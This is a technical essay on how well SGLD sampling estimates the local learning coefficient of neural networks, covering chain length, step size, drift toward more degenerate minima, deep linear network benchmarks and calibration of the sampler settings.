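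More data can unintentionally make a chain local. The largest stable step size is proportional to 1/t, so for a fixed number of steps, the reach shrinks as t grows. If each step removes a tenth of x at (0,1), a chain of 10,000 steps has a reach of 2.6 with a thousand examples and 0.12 with a million. The origin is at distance 1, so the first chain travels much farther than that distance while the second stays close to its start, even with the same γ.

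### Extra steps and flat loss traces

Lau and colleagues run the chain until the recorded loss stops rising. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean serious underestimation, and say that running too many steps wastes time but does not reduce accuracy. For their deep linear networks and ResNet18, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

This advice is sensible if the target distribution is local. Otherwise, extra steps can replace a correct local estimate with a wrong one. From (0,1), the loss trace rises for a few dozen steps, levels off at an average excess of about 0.5/t, and later falls toward 0.25/t. Someone who stopped on the first plateau would see a flat trace and get the coefficient of (0,1). If they instead ran a much longer chain and kept only the last tenth, they would also see a flat trace, but they would have discarded the local part and would report the origin's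 coefficient.

A low estimate can therefore come from a chain that is too short or one that is too long. The trace helps to tell these apart, because it is still rising if the stiff directions have not settled and falls if the chain is moving into a more degenerate region. In a large network both can happen at once, since some directions may take far longer to settle than others. A slow rise from these directions could offset a fall, so a flat trace is only weak evidence that the chain has settled near w*.

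Reporting the estimate at several chain lengths, with the other settings unchanged, would be more informative than reporting it at only one. A rise, a long plateau and a later fall would suggest that the plateau is the local value. If there is no plateau, there is no particular reason to trust the estimate at one length over the others.

The plateau may also be too short to measure with one chain. At (0,1) with n = 1000 and ε = 0.0005, about 2% of chains have arrived after 200 steps. Those 200 steps are equivalent to about 14 independent draws, so an estimate from one chain has a standard deviation of about 0.19, which is most of the gap between 1/2 and 1/4. Averaging twenty separate chains would reduce that to about 0.04. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also treats the effective number of independent samples as more important than the number of steps,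 and suggests four to eight chains.

Cai separates the roles of the settings more sharply, saying that the width of the Gaussian sets the scale of the measurement and the total chain length only controls how consistently the sampler measures it. This holds once the chain is much longer than 2/(εγ). Cai's tests on u² and u²v² used 100,000 steps and a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. The expected estimate of 0.526 for u² implies a step size of about 10⁻⁵ in the notation used here. The reach is then 1 and 2/(εγ) is about 800,000 steps, so the chain length still helped to set the scale in these tests.

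### Choosing the step size

Large steps have an error of their own. In a direction with loss h·u², each step multiplies u by 1 − εth before adding noise. This raises the contribution from 1/2 to

½ / (1 − εth/2).

At εth = 0.1 it is 0.526, the same as the value for Cai's test. At εth = 2 the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the shallowest direction that matters determines how many steps the chain needs. If one is a million times steeper than the other, the chain needs at least several hundred thousand steps to settle in both.

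Steps that are too small cause the opposite problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* warns that the chain may freeze and return an estimate near zero. A frozen chain stays local, but it has not moved far enough for the loss to rise noticeably.

To choose a step size, Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. That sampler proposes a step in the same way as SGLD, then accepts it with probability

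min( 1, π(w′)·q(w | w′) / (π(w)·q(w′ | w)) ),

where w is the current point, w′ is the proposed one, π is the target density and q gives the probability of proposing one point from the other. Rejecting some proposals corrects the error from finite steps. Lau and colleagues only calculate the probability, for perhaps one step in twenty, and never reject anything. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

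Their appendix says to increase the step size when the average is below this range, which appears to be a mistake. A low acceptance probability is a sign of large numerical errors, which smaller steps reduce. When the average is above the range, a larger step saves time.

The diagnostic checks whether each step is accurate, but not where the steps lead. In the running example, a chain with small steps would have an acceptance probability near 1 all the way from (0,1) to the origin. A good acceptance rate therefore rules out inaccurate steps as a source of error, but does not show that the chain stayed near its starting point.

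A step size that suits one point may also not suit another. In their deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues found a wide spread of acceptance rates at a single step size, which they attributed to differences in local geometry between models and between neighbourhoods. This complicates comparisons, which need the same settings at both points. At a common step size, a chain at (0,0.5) takes 16 times as long to settle as one at (0,1), and reaches the origin in a quarter of the time. A fair comparison therefore needs a chain length that is long enough for both chains to settle but too short for either to reach the origin.

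### Chains that fall to a lower loss

When a chain escapes to a lower loss and gives a negative estimate, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ. Smaller steps or a shorter chain can leave the chain exploring too little, and a larger γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. Their advice to shorten the chain seems to conflict with their view that extra steps do no harm. If the problem persists, they suggest lowering the step size while lengthening the chain. If the two changes cancel, the chain can travel just as far, so this removes numerical errors but does not prevent an escape that the loss itself allows.

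Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in their six-feature model. They first used ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps for all the critical points that training might visit. This gave negative estimates for highly degenerate points. To get usable values, they then chose a step size by hand for each group of critical points with similar loss, and ran 10,000 steps for every group.

The chosen step sizes range from 5×10⁻⁷ for the points with the highest loss to 5×10⁻⁵ for the pentagon, the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon. The reach is about 0.7 for those three, the same as under the original setting, but only 0.07 for the highest-loss points. The tuning therefore prevented escapes from the highest-loss points at least partly by keeping the chains ten times closer to where they started.

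The pentagon and the hexagon had the same step size, so their estimates are comparable. Comparisons between points with different step sizes are less secure. With n = 5000 and β = 1/log n, the chain needs about 3400/h steps to settle along a direction with loss h·u² at the smallest step size, and about 34/h at the largest. The points with the lowest estimates also had the smallest step sizes, so directions along which the chain had not settled may account for some of the difference.

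An escape does not always produce a negative estimate. Chen and colleagues saw a transition during training from a variant of the square, with a loss of 0.104, to the pentagon, with a loss of 0.069. The chains they ran along the training trajectory used 1,000 examples, so t is about 145, and the drop in loss subtracts about 5.1 from the estimate. If a sampling chain made the same transition early and stayed near the pentagon, the pentagon's own coefficient would add 7. The result would be about 1.9, which is plausible but far below the 5.8 they obtained for this square with tuned steps. The error would be obvious only in a colder chain, such as one at t = 587, where the same escape would give about −14.

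Chen and colleagues report that the negative estimates were still in the right order, with more degenerate points having lower values. Differences in loss could have produced this order, because the more degenerate critical points in their model generally have higher losses, so chains that escape from them fall further and give more negative estimates. Points in one set of minima all have the same loss, so this effect would not help to order their estimates.

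## Tests on deep linear networks with known local values

A direct test for interference from a more degenerate neighbour needs a model with many minima of equal loss and a known local learning coefficient at each one. Deep linear networks meet both conditions and can have millions of parameters. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of its layers. Many different sets of layers have the same product, and together they form a set of minima with a complicated shape.

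### Exact coefficients from matrix ranks

For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N and target matrix M, the excess loss is the sum of the squared entries of W_N⋯W₁ − M, up to a factor that depends on the inputs. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) explains that exact coefficients are hard to find for models like this because their minima are not isolated and the usual shortcut of reading λ off the exponents in the loss often fails.

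In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient on the whole set of minima. It depends only on the widths of the layers and the rank of the target. If every layer is a d × d matrix and the target has rank r, then with D = d − r the formula becomes

lowest λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)D²/(4N) + N·f(1 − f)/4,

where f is the fractional part of D/N. For two layers of width 40 and a target of rank 20, this gives 750. A regular model with the same 3,200 parameters would have a coefficient of 1,600.

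Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, stated the result more simply. The set of minima consists of several pieces, which can have different dimensions. The codimension of a piece is the number of independent conditions a parameter must satisfy to lie on it. The lowest λ is half the codimension of the largest piece.

They also classify individual minima by rank pattern, which lists the rank of every layer and of every product of consecutive layers. Two parameters with the same rank pattern differ only by a change of basis between the layers, so they have the same local learning coefficient. A network of given widths has only finitely many rank patterns.

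Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved the codimension rule for the lowest coefficient and expected it to hold at every minimum as well. *From Global to Local* states this local version as a theorem for layers of equal width: take the pieces that pass through the chosen minimum, find the one with the smallest codimension, and halve it. For two layers of ranks r₁ and r₂, the theorem reduces to

λ = ½ [ d² − max x(D − x) ],

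where x runs over the whole numbers from r₁ − r to d − r₂. The lowest coefficient occurs where this range includes D/2, or one of the nearest whole numbers if D is odd.

### Two minima of one small network

The smallest useful case has two layers, A and then B, each a 2 × 2 matrix, and a target of zero. The excess loss is K = ‖BA‖², the sum of the four squared entries of BA. Among their examples, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the three pieces of its set of minima:

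- A = 0, with codimension 4;
- B = 0, with codimension 4;
- A and B both singular with BA = 0, with codimension 3.

Near the minimum where A is zero and B is the identity, B stays invertible, so K rises quadratically in all four entries of A, and λ = 4 × ½ = 2.

Now let B be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, and keep A = 0. The loss is zero for every s. Near s = 0, after a change of coordinates, it behaves like

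a₁₁² + a₁₂² + s²(a₂₁² + a₂₂²).

The first two terms contribute ½ each. The last term is the product of s², which has learning coefficient ½, and a sum of two squares, which has learning coefficient 1. A product of functions of separate variables has the smaller of the factors' learning coefficients, so this term also contributes ½. The total is 3/2 at s = 0, compared with 2 at every other s.

This network therefore has the same structure as the running example, with s in place of the distance b. When A = 0 and B is invertible, the distance to the nearest more degenerate minimum equals the smallest singular value of B, because B must move that far to become singular.

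Weak Gaussian localization also fails here. With n = 1,000,000, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, integrating the localized distribution centred at A = 0 and B equal to the identity gives an estimate of 1.50, but the true coefficient there is 2. Even a perfect sampler would therefore return almost exactly the coefficient of the neighbouring points.

A short chain would do better. Averaging over the last two entries of A gives s a density proportional to 1/s², just as averaging over x did for y in the running example. The chain therefore drifts toward the singular matrices at a similar speed and reaches them in roughly s²/ε steps, which is about half a million for s = 0.5 and ε = 5×10⁻⁷.

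### Random minima compared with the lowest coefficient

Furman and Lau (2024) reported the first large test in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, and Lau and colleagues later included it in their paper. Furman and Lau built random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. For each network they drew Gaussian weight matrices and, with probability one half, reduced a matrix to a random lower rank. They used the product of the matrices as the target, and started the chain at the minimum given by the matrices themselves.

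The published test includes 545 networks, 54 of them in the largest class. Some other runs failed because the chain diverged. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values over the whole range of sizes, both when the chains started at the known minimum and when they started at parameters found by ordinary training.

A randomly drawn minimum may have a higher coefficient than Aoyagi's value. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were. Rank patterns now make it possible to calculate the difference.

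One example has two layers of width 40, where the first has rank 20 and the second is invertible. The target has rank 20, so Aoyagi's value is 750, but x can only be zero at this minimum, so the local coefficient is 800. Compared with Aoyagi's value, a correct local estimate would look 7% too high, while an estimate from a chain that had moved entirely to more degenerate minima would look exactly right.

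The difference grows as the rank of the first layer falls. If every rank is equally likely, the local coefficient is on average about 10% above the lowest one in this setting. The difference is largest when the first layer is zero, where it is a third of the lowest coefficient. A 10% error is hard to see on a plot where the coefficients span several orders of magnitude.

Some networks in the test could not have shown any such difference. If none of a network's matrices has reduced rank, the target has the highest rank that the widths allow. The set of minima is then smooth, and every point on it has the same coefficient. This should have been the case for about 12% of the networks in the smallest class.

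The test is good evidence that the estimates are roughly the right size in very large models. The chains had a short reach, about 0.07 in the smallest networks, so most of them probably stayed local, but the comparison with Aoyagi's value does not test whether they did.

Furman and Lau also tracked a modified version of the estimate as a deep linear network trained. The network started from very small weights and learned matrices of increasing rank, pausing near a saddle point at each stage. The estimate rose whenever the training loss dropped. This shows that the estimate can detect a change in rank, but the saddle points have different losses, so they do not belong to one set of minima.

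### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland revised their benchmark in *From Global to Local* to compare estimates with the true local value at each starting point. All layers in a network have the same width d. They write each layer as a matrix of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column, which makes its ranks easy to count. They then multiply the layers by random invertible matrices, which removes this simple form without changing the rank pattern.

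Each special parameter has r ones in the same diagonal positions in every layer, where the rank r is at most d/2. The remaining directions are zero in every layer, so many pieces of the set of minima meet at these parameters. They are the most degenerate minima, and Aoyagi's formula gives their local learning coefficients.

For generic parameters, they choose each layer's rank separately, from 1 to d, and shuffle its rows and columns. They redraw the layers if their product is zero. To find the coefficient, a program has to search for every piece of the set of minima that passes through the point. The number of pieces grows quickly with depth and width, so the generic tests use only two to five layers with widths from 5 to 50. The largest possible network has 12,500 parameters, while the tests at special parameters use networks with up to about 100 million.

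The sampling settings are n = 1,000,000, β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and minibatches of 500. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps, and the estimate uses only the last 10%. Every experiment covers 100 randomly generated learning problems.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with four related samplers. RMSPropSGLD gives each parameter its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC gives the chain momentum and slows it with constant friction. SGNHT also uses momentum but adjusts the friction during the run to keep the chain at the intended temperature.

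| Sampler | Generic parameters | Special parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Similar accuracy |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy |
| RMSPropSGLD | Consistently too high | At most slightly too high |
| AdamSGLD | Consistently too high | At most slightly too high |

In the small networks, all five samplers gave more variable estimates at special parameters than at generic ones, and SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. In larger networks, where only special parameters were available, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were more accurate and worked over a wider range of step sizes. Their advantage was clear in networks with 1 million and 10 million parameters, less clear at 100,000, and narrower at 100 million.

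SGLD's low estimates at special parameters cannot come from a more degenerate neighbour, because no minimum of the same loss has a lower coefficient. A larger step size did not help much and caused more chains to fail numerically.

One possible cause of the error is that the chain settles slowly. At a special parameter of a five-layer network, the loss rises only as the tenth power of the distance in directions that are zero in every layer. If ten such directions remain in each layer and ε = 5×10⁻⁷, the chain takes about 13,000 steps to reach points where the loss is large enough to confine it, compared with about 250 steps in a two-layer network. The benchmark discards the first 45,000 steps, which should cover this initial phase, but the chain must still spread out along the set of minima afterwards. Slow settling may therefore explain only part of the error.

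Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD at generic parameters. A more degenerate neighbour would lower an estimate, so these errors must have another source. They could also hide a neighbour's influence by cancelling it out.

The choice of step size could also hide interference from a neighbouring point. For each sampler, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size that gave the most accurate estimates on average. SGLD's estimates rise when the steps are too large and fall when a neighbour interferes, so tuning against known values could make the two errors offset each other. Someone working with an ordinary trained network has no known values to tune against and should expect larger errors.

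In the table, SGLD underestimates the local learning coefficient at the more degenerate points, and the two adaptive samplers overestimate it at the less degenerate ones. Both errors make the gap between special and generic parameters look larger than it is. If the same errors appeared at two minima of one network, they would help put the estimates in the right order but exaggerate the difference between them.

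### How much interference the benchmark could detect

SGLD's estimates at generic parameters were not too low. This is the best direct evidence so far that the estimates can be local in networks with thousands of parameters, but its strength depends on how much lower they could have been.

In wide two-layer networks, the layer ranks r₁ and r₂ are spread evenly from 1 to d, and the rank of the layers' product is close to r₁r₂/d. Averaging the formula for the coefficient over these ranks shows that about 39% of generic parameters have the lowest possible coefficient. At the other 61%, the gap to the lowest coefficient averages about 4% of the local value and never exceeds 25%.

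Even if a chain moved completely to the most degenerate minima, a typical two-layer estimate would therefore change by only a few per cent. Hitchcock and Hoogland judge the samplers mainly from plots of estimated against true values, where a shift this small would be easy to miss. Deeper networks can have larger gaps, approaching 40% of the local coefficient with five layers, but only if one layer has very low rank and the others are almost invertible.

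A more sensitive test would select minima whose local coefficient is far above the lowest coefficient on the same set of minima. With two layers of width 50, for example, a first layer of rank 1 and an invertible second layer give a coefficient of 1,250, while the lowest on the set is 950. An estimate near 1,250 would be strong evidence that the SGLD chain had stayed local, and one near 950 would show that it had not.

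The benchmark also does not vary the distance to a more degenerate minimum, although its construction sets a lower limit on that distance. The random matrices that disguise the layers have singular values between 0.61 and 1.65, so every nonzero singular value of a layer, or of a product of consecutive layers, lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Reaching a more degenerate minimum requires lowering the rank of at least one layer or product. In a network with up to five layers, the parameters must move at least 0.12 to do this, and at least 0.37 if the rank of a single layer falls.

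The chains probably had a similar reach. The inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, so their variance is about 33. At the benchmark's temperature, SGLD diverges in a direction with loss 33u² when ε exceeds about 8×10⁻⁷. A chain of 50,000 steps at that limit has a reach of about 0.2. The Gaussian with γ = 1 would need millions of steps to have much effect, so it did little to keep the chains near their starting points.

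Reach alone can also understate the risk in a wide network. Suppose A = 0 and the smallest singular value of B is s. When s reaches zero, d entries of A become free at the same time, which makes the drift toward that point much stronger than in the 2 × 2 case. If the other singular values stay fixed, the expected arrival time is about

s²/((d − 1)ε) steps.

For d = 20, s = 0.5 and ε = 5×10⁻⁷, this is about 26,000 steps, roughly half the length of a benchmark chain. The new minimum would have a coefficient of 190.5 instead of 200, so the estimate would fall by only about 5%. The benchmark excludes this starting point because its product is zero, but similar drift could occur at generic parameters whose layers have unequal ranks.

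The accurate SGLD estimates are therefore compatible with chains that stayed near their starting points, and with some chains that reached slightly more degenerate minima. They rule out a large and consistent drop at generic parameters under these settings. The benchmark contains no pairs of minima closer than about 0.1, so SGLD's ability to separate such pairs remains untested.

### Order across different networks

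For many uses, only the order of two estimates matters. Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated the order preservation rate at special parameters in four classes of networks, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. In the larger classes, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Both also started to rank networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values, which supports the argument that order is easier to recover than magnitude.

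Each pair in this score consists of two different networks, often with very different widths. At a fixed depth and a fixed ratio of rank to width, the coefficient is roughly proportional to the square of the width. In the class with about 10 million parameters, widths range from 500 to 2,000, so width alone can change the coefficient by a factor of 16.

Most pairs are therefore easy to rank. The coefficient of a generic two-layer minimum is typically within 4% of the lowest coefficient on its set. If only the width varied, about 3% of pairs in this class would have coefficients that close. An estimator that guessed the order of those pairs at random and ranked all the others correctly would still score about 98%, so a high order-preservation rate does not show that an estimator can rank two minima of the same network.

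The special parameters of one network all have the same coefficient, so they cannot provide such a comparison. A suitable test would fix the architecture and the target, draw pairs of minima with different rank patterns, and score only whether the estimator orders the two coefficients in each pair correctly. The theorem for generic parameters already gives the true coefficients for this test, at least for small networks.

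### Degeneracy that these networks lack

In every deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of a piece of the set of minima, but for other models this value is only an upper bound on λ. On the x-axis of the running example, half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that deep linear networks therefore do not cover all the degeneracy that learning models can have.

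Except where pieces of the set of minima meet, the loss of a deep linear network rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the set. Two points away from these intersections can therefore have different local learning coefficients only if they have different numbers of flat directions. A method that only counted the directions in which the loss is curved would be correct at these points, but not in the running example.

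The benchmark's generic parameters include many points where pieces meet, so it tests more than this kind of counting. But it contains no pair of minima that have the same number of flat directions and differ only in how the loss rises, quadratically at one and as a fourth power at the other. Good results on deep linear networks therefore don't show whether SGLD can resolve such a pair in a larger model.

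## Comparing points within one trained network

Suppose SGLD chains started at two points of a trained network give estimates of 50 and 40, with little variation between chains. At these sampler settings, the average excess loss is higher around the first point. Whether that point also has the higher local learning coefficient depends on the errors in the two estimates, which nobody can measure without knowing the true values.

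If the first chain's estimate is a fraction q₁ of the true coefficient λ₁, and the second's is a fraction q₂ of a smaller true coefficient λ₂, the estimates are in the correct order only if q₂/q₁ is below λ₁/λ₂. When λ₁ is twice λ₂, q₂ can be almost twice q₁ without reversing the order. In wide two-layer linear networks, the coefficient at a generic minimum is typically about 4% above the lowest coefficient on its set of minima, so the fractions would have to agree to within about 4%.

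### Identical settings, unequal errors

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* calls it vital to hold the sampler settings constant when comparing estimates. This removes differences that the settings alone would cause, but the errors can still differ between points. The ratio γ/t acts as a cutoff on curvature, and the product εT determines the directions in which the chain settles and the neighbours it can reach. The same values can therefore work at a steep, isolated point and fail at a shallow point with a more degenerate neighbour.

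An experiment with polynomials shows how much curvature affects the estimates even when the true local learning coefficients are equal. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 on three intervals, the widest from −1 to 1 and the narrowest from −0.5 to 0.5, with the same sampler settings throughout. The estimates were below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and they were lowest on the narrowest interval. Low curvature is a more likely cause than the paper's suggestion that different polynomials can give the same function on a limited interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the true local learning coefficient does not depend on the interval. The curvature does, however. On the narrowest interval, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output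 by at most a millionth, so the loss hardly changes and that direction adds little to the estimate.

Unequal errors can also reverse the order of two points. In the running example, K = x²y⁴, the points (0,0.1) and (1,0) belong to the same set of minima and have coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 100, integrating the localized distribution gives estimates of 0.10 at (0,0.1) and 0.22 at (1,0). The loss near (0,0.1) is so shallow that the Gaussian restricts x much more than the loss does, while the same Gaussian has little effect at (1,0) because the loss there is steeper.

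With γ = 1, both estimates are about 0.25, because the chain from (0,0.1) then samples the area around the origin. Even a perfect sampler therefore gives the wrong order at the other γ and no detectable order at γ = 1. Tuning γ separately for each point would not help, because (0,0.1) is too close to the origin for any γ to work.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

People often estimate the coefficient at checkpoints saved during training, where the gradient is not zero. Some points near the checkpoint w* then have lower loss than w* itself, so the chain can reach losses below the baseline the estimator subtracts.

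Cai works out the extreme case, a loss that is exactly linear around the checkpoint:

L(w* + u) = L(w*) + g·u,

where g is the gradient and u the displacement. Let h be the standard deviation of the Gaussian, so that γ = 1/h². The localized density is proportional to

exp( −t·g·u − ‖u‖²/(2h²) ).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −‖u + th²g‖²/(2h²) plus a constant. The chain therefore samples a Gaussian of the same width, but with its centre moved downhill by th²‖g‖. The average of g·u is −th²‖g‖², and multiplying it by t gives

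λ̂ = −t²h²‖g‖².

This loss has no curvature and no minimum, so the negative estimate comes from the slope alone. The same slope pushes the variance-based estimate in the opposite direction, to +t²h²‖g‖², because g·u has variance h²‖g‖².

Real losses also have curvature. For a narrow Gaussian, Cai's expansion adds a positive term, th²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. This term and the negative gradient term are both proportional to h², so making a narrow Gaussian narrower shrinks the reading without changing its sign. The reading is negative if ‖g‖² exceeds the sum of the curvatures divided by 2t, which is more likely in a colder chain.

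With a wider Gaussian, the chain can move to the bottom of the valley. If the loss there is Δ lower than at the checkpoint, the estimate is roughly λ − tΔ. At t = 1000, if two checkpoints have the same λ but their losses are 0.01 and 0.03 above the bottoms of their valleys, their estimates would differ by about 20.

Cai measured this problem in five three-layer networks trained for 100 epochs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Cai ran five chains from each checkpoint, with t = 10,000. At epoch 1, the usual estimate averaged −3161, which means the chains' losses averaged about 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79. The average estimate became positive only between epochs 8 and 9.

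The same chains can give other readings if the baseline or the statistic changes. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Statistic, multiplied by t or t² | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss above the checkpoint's loss | −3161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss above the lowest on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss above the lowest on the final checkpoint's chain | 4322 | 503 | 91 |
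| Variance of the loss | 3084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance corrected for minibatch noise | 1385 | 180 | 228 |

In every network, the first and last statistics rose between epochs 40 and 100, and the other three fell. Even the direction of a trend can therefore depend on how the user computes the estimate from the sampled losses.

Cai also repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with Gaussians half, twice and four times as wide. At epoch 40, the corrected variance ranged from 65 with the narrowest Gaussian to 840 with the widest. The late rise appeared in all but one of the 20 combinations of network and width. It averaged 5.5, 48, 101 and 53 from the narrowest Gaussian to the widest. At the widest, its standard deviation across networks was 74.

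The late rise is therefore reproducible, but its cause is unclear. When Cai removed the part of the loss variation that followed the local gradient, the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The widths also scale with the size of the checkpoint's parameters, so the same multiplier can give different values of γ at different epochs.

Elliott and colleagues interpret the estimate as an approximation to the true coefficient only near a local minimum. Anyone comparing checkpoints therefore needs to check that the gradients are small enough to keep the slope term well below the difference between the estimates.

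### Estimates for parts of a network

The chain can also start from one checkpoint and move only some of the parameters, to show which part of the network is degenerate. Shirodkar (2026) tried this at three levels of detail in *Measuring Dead Directions*. The checkpoint came from a transformer trained to add two numbers modulo a fixed number, after it had learned to generalize. Some of its hidden units were dead, meaning their incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed to almost zero.

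The hidden units square the output of a ReLU. If a dead unit's incoming and outgoing weights both grow in proportion to s, the activation grows as s² and the unit's effect on the output as s³. The loss then grows as s⁶, which on its own would give a coefficient of 1/6. Shirodkar recovered this exponent without sampling, by moving the parameters along this direction and measuring how quickly the model's predictions became more sensitive to further movement.

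Shirodkar first calibrated the SGLD sampler on a grid of 25 settings. The Gelman–Rubin statistic in the table compares variation between chains with variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree.

| Parameters the chain could move | Estimate | Gelman–Rubin statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 116.7 ± 2.2 | 0.99 |
| One feed-forward block | 147 ± 2 | 0.99 |
| One dead unit | Negative | No setting passed |

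The estimate for the dead unit is wrong because it is negative, and a local learning coefficient cannot be negative. The loss barely changes when a dead unit's weights change, so a slight slope left over from training, or noise in the baseline, may be enough to make the estimate negative. Shirodkar concludes that the sampler cannot resolve a single direction.

The other two estimates look precise but are hard to reconcile. If the checkpoint were a minimum with a quadratic loss around it, and both estimates came from chains that had reached equilibrium at the same γ and t, the estimate for one block could not exceed the estimate for the whole network. It does, so at least one of these conditions failed, even though the chains within each estimate agreed.

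The calibration also did not transfer to a similar network with a different activation function, where the same settings gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 with a Gelman–Rubin statistic of 1.30.

Shirodkar then compared 18 checkpoints of networks with the same task and architecture, trained with several optimizers. No single setting gave positive, converged estimates at all of them. Separate tuning gave such estimates at 11 checkpoints but not at the other seven. At those 11, the estimates separated two families of optimizers in the same way as a count of dead units did. Within a single training run, however, the estimate and the count moved in opposite directions, and nobody knows which followed the true coefficient.

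In another group of networks, trained with seven optimizers, Shirodkar compared the estimates for the feed-forward block with two quantities calculated from its curvatures. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the effective number of parameters, which gives more weight to directions with higher curvature, but only 0.29 with an unweighted count of directions. A difference between two such estimates may therefore mostly reflect how many directions have curvature above the cutoff.

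### Calibration without known values

For most trained networks, people choose the SGLD settings by sweeping them and looking for stable behaviour. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* varied the step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints, adding values until one combination gave healthy chains at every checkpoint, and then checked the loss traces at each one.

Carroll and colleagues checked their common setting for transformers by running eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500. Within the 1,500 steps they kept, the average loss over the first tenth differed from the average over the last half by less than 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints, and by less than 2% at 22. Most chains were far from converged according to a standard convergence test, but Carroll and colleagues judged the remaining trends too small to matter.

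However, the chains may still have been spreading, because with this step size and γ the Gaussian would need about 4 million steps to limit the spread.

Ji and colleagues chose their settings for Pythia-1B by calibrating on one attention head at a single checkpoint. This makes a sweep over thousands of combinations practical, but curvature can change during training, so the settings may not suit other checkpoints.

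*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), by Shirodkar and P. J. Narayanan, tests 25 combinations of step size and γ for each task. It rejects those with a Gelman–Rubin statistic above 1.10 or too few effectively independent samples, then selects the one with the smallest relative scatter. A run about nine times longer checks that the estimate has levelled off. The paper marks failed calibrations as unusable. This procedure catches unstable chains, but it can miss drift, because four chains that all drift to the same degenerate neighbour can agree perfectly. The longer run is a better check for drift, unless the chains have already finished drifting in the shorter one.

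Sweeps can also reveal differences between samplers. *From Global to Local* estimated the coefficients of individual attention heads during training at four step sizes. RMSPropSGLD, which uses adaptive steps, gave more consistent curves than SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed with obvious numerical errors, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values. Consistent curves are not necessarily accurate, though, since RMSPropSGLD consistently overestimated the coefficient at generic minima of deep linear networks.

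*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* also chose settings for a deep linear network by matching estimates to the network's known coefficient. A transformer has no known coefficient to match, and settings borrowed from another network may not work, as the failed transfer in Shirodkar's study shows.

The usual defence of these comparisons is that trends can be right even if all the values are wrong. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* takes this position, stating that exact comparisons with theory are complicated but that estimates can be compared with each other at fixed settings.

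This defence works best for large changes. Elliott and colleagues followed 25 agents through three phases of training, in which they learned progressively better routes to a goal. The estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations between agents of 6, 47 and 85. If the true coefficient had not risen between the first two phases, the sampler would have had to recover a fraction of it at least 4.4 times larger in the second phase than in the first; for the last two phases, the factor is 2.6. The increases also coincided with changes in behaviour, as the theory predicted.

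The three phases have different regrets, however, so their minima do not belong to one set. Two minima of one network with the same loss may have coefficients that differ by only a few per cent, and they may behave identically on the training distribution. No independent evidence would then support a small difference in the estimates, and errors that differ by only a few per cent could produce it.

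### What a sweep over γ and T can reveal

If a point has a more degenerate neighbour on the same set of minima, the estimate should rise, level off and then fall in a sweep over γ, as it should in a sweep over T. With very long chains, it rises as γ weakens and constrains the chain less, and falls when the neighbour begins to dominate.

A fall after a plateau therefore suggests a more degenerate neighbour, but other causes can look similar. One check is whether the estimate levels off. With a neighbour, it settles at a second positive level, the neighbour's own coefficient, whereas on a steady slope it keeps falling in proportion to 1/γ and becomes negative.

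Another check is to halve ε and double T, which keeps the reach √(εT) the same. A fall caused by a neighbour should then still occur at the same reach. If it moves or disappears, numerical error is a more likely cause.

The two sweeps should also give similar distances. In the running example with a million data points, half the chains from (0,1) arrive at the origin when the reach is about 0.65. In a sweep over γ, the estimate falls halfway when the standard deviation of the Gaussian is about 0.38. Both values are below the true distance of 1 but of the same order of magnitude.

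A test by Cai shows that sampler error can look like the effect of a nearby point with a different λ. Chains of 100,000 steps sampled the loss u²v², whose minima all have λ = 1/2, around the point (0.2, 0.2). The estimate was 3.31 with the smallest steps, fell to 0.30 with steps ten times larger, then rose gradually to 0.57 at the largest step size. The initial fall came from the sampler, since the minima do not differ in λ. The loss at (0.2, 0.2) is above its minimum, and chains with the smallest steps did not have time to descend.

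*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, with no plateau. Without a plateau, a sweep over γ does not show where the estimate stops reflecting w* and starts reflecting its neighbours.

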